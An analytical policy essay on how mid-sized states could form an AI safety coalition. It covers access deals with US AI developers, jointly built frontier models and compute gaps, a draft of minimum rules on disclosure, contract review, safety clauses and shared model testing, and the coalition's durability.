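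His alternative is for each government to pursue its national interest by defending against AI misuse, keeping its economy useful to AI developers and securing access to the best models. He suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could offer a data centre of about one gigawatt, built in one to two years, in return for the same commercial access that American customers have. He prefers agreements with companies, because Washington can use a deal between governments as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it did with Britain over food standards. A company that had promised access in exchange for a data centre would also have a reason to lobby against American restrictions.

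Chatham House goes further, arguing that the most coherent path for many mid-sized states is to align fully with one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. Forethought, a research organisation, also stresses access and doubts that these states could catch up by building their own frontier models.

Alex Amadori, who worked on the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal, has conceded part of Leicht's point about defection. In an online discussion, a critic said that Washington could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Amadori agreed that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. He also thought that only governments truly convinced of the danger would hold out. However, a government that fears it may one day have to leave will be less willing to join if the penalties are heavy.

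A stronger reply is that Leicht's own strategies are open to the same pressure. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj makes this argument about another of Leicht's proposals, a joint project by allied states to build a frontier model. Washington could pick off its members one by one, as it could with any other coalition. Because the politics are equally hard either way, guywj argues, states should start with the option that would do them the least harm if it failed. They could pool the parts of the AI supply chain they already control and use them to negotiate for access.

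Access contracts have a similar weakness. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models did not break the principle of equal access, because nobody had access. But the order applied only to foreign nationals, so a company that could check its users' citizenship could have kept serving only Americans, whatever it had promised other governments.

States have real assets they could pool, but these have limits as leverage. The examples in guywj's post are the Dutch company ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Of those seven countries, only the Netherlands, Canada, Norway and Germany signed the Call at its launch. guywj also admits that ASML has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and very little leverage, because Washington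 can respond in other areas such as defence and finance.

The reply supports a smaller bargain, in which a member loses little by staying loyal while others leave. It does not support the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement, whose members would have to give up a lot early. Leicht's objection is also much weaker when members give up little by making the coalition's demand, since they then gain little by dropping it.

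### Building models together

A frontier model built jointly by mid-sized states would give them an alternative when a company offers poor terms. Membership in the project would also be a benefit that the others could withdraw from a state that defected.

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues argues that states should share the cost of training an AI model, which is about the same whether ten million or five hundred million people use it. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The blueprint says that pooling would also help with talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those researchers presumably work in the United States now, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return home.

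Compute is the main obstacle. The blueprint counts the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, and 1,079,000 in the United States, nearly 14 times as many. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap only if American companies stopped building. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say in *Access is Not Safety*, written for Uppsala University, that Europe has roughly a tenth of American compute, and they expect a substantial gap through 2030.

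Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting with a small group of countries that contribute different things. Sweden, for instance, could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers. New techniques let data centres in several countries train one model together, so no single site would need enough power for the whole training run. But nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of these techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. The techniques also only combine the compute that Europe already has.

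Estimates of the cost vary widely. The blueprint projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht puts a competitive project at about $500 billion over four years. The estimates probably differ mainly because his covers everything needed to reach the frontier and stay there, while the blueprint's figures cover one run and one cluster. According to Brookings, an American think tank, five US companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much as Leicht's entire four-year project in about nine months.

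The pooled model might be useful as a fallback during a suspension, even if it were a year out of date. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, dismisses anything short of competing at the frontier as "sovereignty theatre". He is right if the danger is that American companies use exclusive models to build a lasting economic lead, because an older model would not prevent that. But a state that mainly fears a sudden suspension could accept a much cheaper project.

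The pooled project might also have the wrong members for a safety coalition. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share computing facilities and research. It recommends developing AI first and leaving regulation for later, because most mid-sized states are not interested in regulating AI. Of the six countries it names, only Australia and Canada signed the Call at its launch. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey caution that a multinational developer would not be safety-minded by default, though its members would at least have a say in how it trained and tested its models.

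A pooled model would take years to build, and until it existed a member would lose nothing by being excluded from it. A coalition needs a benefit it can offer sooner if it wants to influence the data-centre contracts its members are now negotiating.

### A minimum set of rules

Shared testing could be that benefit. The Call's signatories already want it, and it needs far less compute than training. The draft below is about the minimum needed to affect what a member signs, and its numbers are only illustrative.

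1. Disclosure. Each member gives the others a list of its agreements with frontier developers, their data-centre partners and their governments, and tells them when it starts negotiating a new one. The list includes non-binding memoranda. It also includes contracts between companies if the state provides money, land or a grid connection.
2. Prior review. Before signing, the member sends a small joint team the parts of the draft that affect testing, incident reports and shutdown. The team has 30 days to check that the draft contains the common clause and nothing that cancels it. If the team does not reply in time, the member may sign.
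3. A common safety clause. Every contract lets the coalition's evaluators test a frontier model before the company runs it at the site or supplies it to the government. The company must report serious incidents to the host, which may tell the other members. The host may order a shutdown for safety reasons, and the company gets no exemption from later safety laws.
4. Shared testing. Members pool their evaluators and unpublished results. A member that signs a contract without the clause loses its seat, its right to request tests and its access to those results until it amends the contract. It still receives urgent warnings.

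The first two rules fix weaknesses in the EU's gas review, which did not cover company contracts, made the reporting of memoranda optional and required officials to make a hard legal judgement about each draft. Under these rules, the question is narrow enough for a few lawyers to answer in a month, and a government cannot claim that it reached a different but equally valid assessment, as EU members could about Huawei.

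The third rule gives the coalition a commitment it can enforce without a treaty, because courts can hold a company to a contract it has signed. In Norway, the data-centre leases are between companies, so the government would have to make the clause a condition of state support or a grid connection.

The fourth rule, the exit charge, is the weakest part of the draft. The pool is worth little without good evaluators, and the strongest national team, Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a country outside the Paris Call. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), the Call's signatories have pledged to test models and share incident warnings, which would give the pool a start. But they also plan to publish their non-sensitive findings, which a defector could still read, so only the confidential part of the work can serve as a penalty.

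Excluding a member is also hard to reconcile with the Call's demand for trusted evaluation in every region. A poor country that signed a bad contract under pressure may need the evaluators more than anyone. It should lose its vote and its access to other countries' confidential results, but it would be reckless not to tell it about a dangerous model running on its territory.

The rules do not require members to refuse a supplier, pass a law or slow anyone's research. The coalition could begin before every government had joined, for example once ten signatories had accepted the rules, including three that host large data centres or plan to. Without some hosts, the common clause would appear in hardly any contracts.

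The EU's AI Act already puts a partial floor beneath the clause for EU members. If a host gave a developer an exemption, the developer would still have to evaluate its models and report serious incidents to sell them in the rest of the bloc. This is similar to the global minimum tax, which lets another country collect the tax that the host gave up. The act requires less than the clause, though, because it does not give a coalition's own evaluators access before release.

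### A hosting deal under the draft rules

Suppose a signatory, M, is negotiating with an American developer for a one-gigawatt data centre. M can have it running within 18 to 24 months, which Leicht considers the realistic standard for a large site, and wants its companies to get new models at the same time as American companies. The developer agrees but asks M to promise that for ten years it will not require any test that American law does not require.

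Suppose the data centre is worth 100 to M and accepting the common clause would cost the developer 15. The developer offers M cheaper services worth 8 in exchange for an exemption from the clause. Without any rules, M would take the offer because nobody else would have to know.

Under the rules, M has already told the other members about the negotiations, and it now sends the draft to the review team. The team finds the exemption within the 30 days, which delay an 18-month project by about 5%. M can still sign. It would gain 8 but lose its place in the testing pool, so it refuses if the pool is worth more than 8 to it. The developer could raise its offer to nearly 15, the amount the exemption saves the developer. To be sure that M refuses, the coalition would need a testing pool worth at least 15 to M.

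The developer may instead threaten to build somewhere else. Another coalition member would have to insist on the same clause, so moving there would save the developer nothing. If the best site outside the coalition cannot get power for another six months and the delay would cost the developer 40, it will accept the clause. If that site is ready and moving would cost only 5, the developer saves 10 by leaving, so its threat is credible. M could then lose the entire data centre, which is worth 100, more than any plausible testing pool. M would probably give in and accept the penalty.

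The exit charge can therefore outweigh a payment for an exemption, but it cannot replace a lost investment. To prevent that loss, the coalition has to ensure that complying with the clause costs the developer less than moving. It could lower the cost of complying by accepting one test of a model everywhere, so that a developer with sites in five member countries does not have to repeat it. It could also recruit more countries with cheap electricity and quick permits, which would leave the developer fewer places to move. This is one reason to include Norway and the UAE from the start, even though both have close ties to American companies.

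Suppose that the data centre opens and, a year later, Washington bars foreign nationals from the developer's newest model. The developer could no longer lawfully let the coalition's evaluators test it. But the clause would prevent the developer from running the untested model at M's site, even for American customers. The developer would lose some of the use of an expensive building, so it would have reason to ask Washington to exempt official evaluators. Leicht expects similar lobbying from companies that have promised access, but here the company would be lobbying for safety tests as well as sales.

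If Washington refused, M would have to choose between waiving the clause and leaving servers idle. Washington might also threaten M with tariffs, and these rules contain no fund to compensate M. A fund would help, as the Montreal Protocol's did, but governments are unlikely to promise each other money in their first agreement. M does benefit from having the same restriction in its contracts as every other member, because Washington then has no special restriction to object to.

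### Speed and staying power

Mark Carney, who has signed both the Call and the Paris text, favours coalitions that form around particular problems. Michael Manulak, a specialist in international affairs at Carleton University, thinks such groups depend too heavily on whoever is in office. CityNews' *Critics warn UN is being sidelined as Carney pushes for ‘flexible’ coalitions* (2026) quotes him as saying that they move fast in a crisis but "lack the institutional roots" to be effective over the longer term. He also warns that they displace the work of UN bodies. Adam Chapnick of the Royal Military College of Canada told a parliamentary committee that China would find it easier to reshape the UN if Canada turned its attention elsewhere.

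David Angell, a senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, answered that there is no time to wait and that the coalitions are meant as a rapid response. Finland's ambassador to Canada, Hanna-Leena Korteniemi, said that smaller groups can build momentum and eventually strengthen the UN. The Call fits her description because its signatories ask UN member states to explore a permanent institution, but they have not said who would do the work in the meantime.

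Some critics think even the coalition is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, said negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The EU could do some of this now. Most of the Call's other signatories have no comparable law on frontier AI, and none of them can make the American government prosecute an American company.

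Manulak's criticism is serious for any AI coalition because the company contracts will outlast the ministers who sign them. Under the draft rules, this could help the coalition. A clause in a fifteen-year hosting contract would survive a change of government unless a new minister reopened the contract to remove it. The testing pool lacks this protection because it needs staff, a budget and secure computers, which a new government could stop paying for within a year.

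An existing organisation could run the pool, but the obvious candidates have drawbacks. The OECD has experience from hosting the minimum tax talks, but the United States is a member and could obstruct the work. An EU agency could not easily answer to Kenya or Singapore. A simpler start would be for one signatory's evaluation institute to house the review team and the register of deals, with members paying several years' contributions in advance. If UN member states later created the institution the Call proposes, the team could move there with its records.
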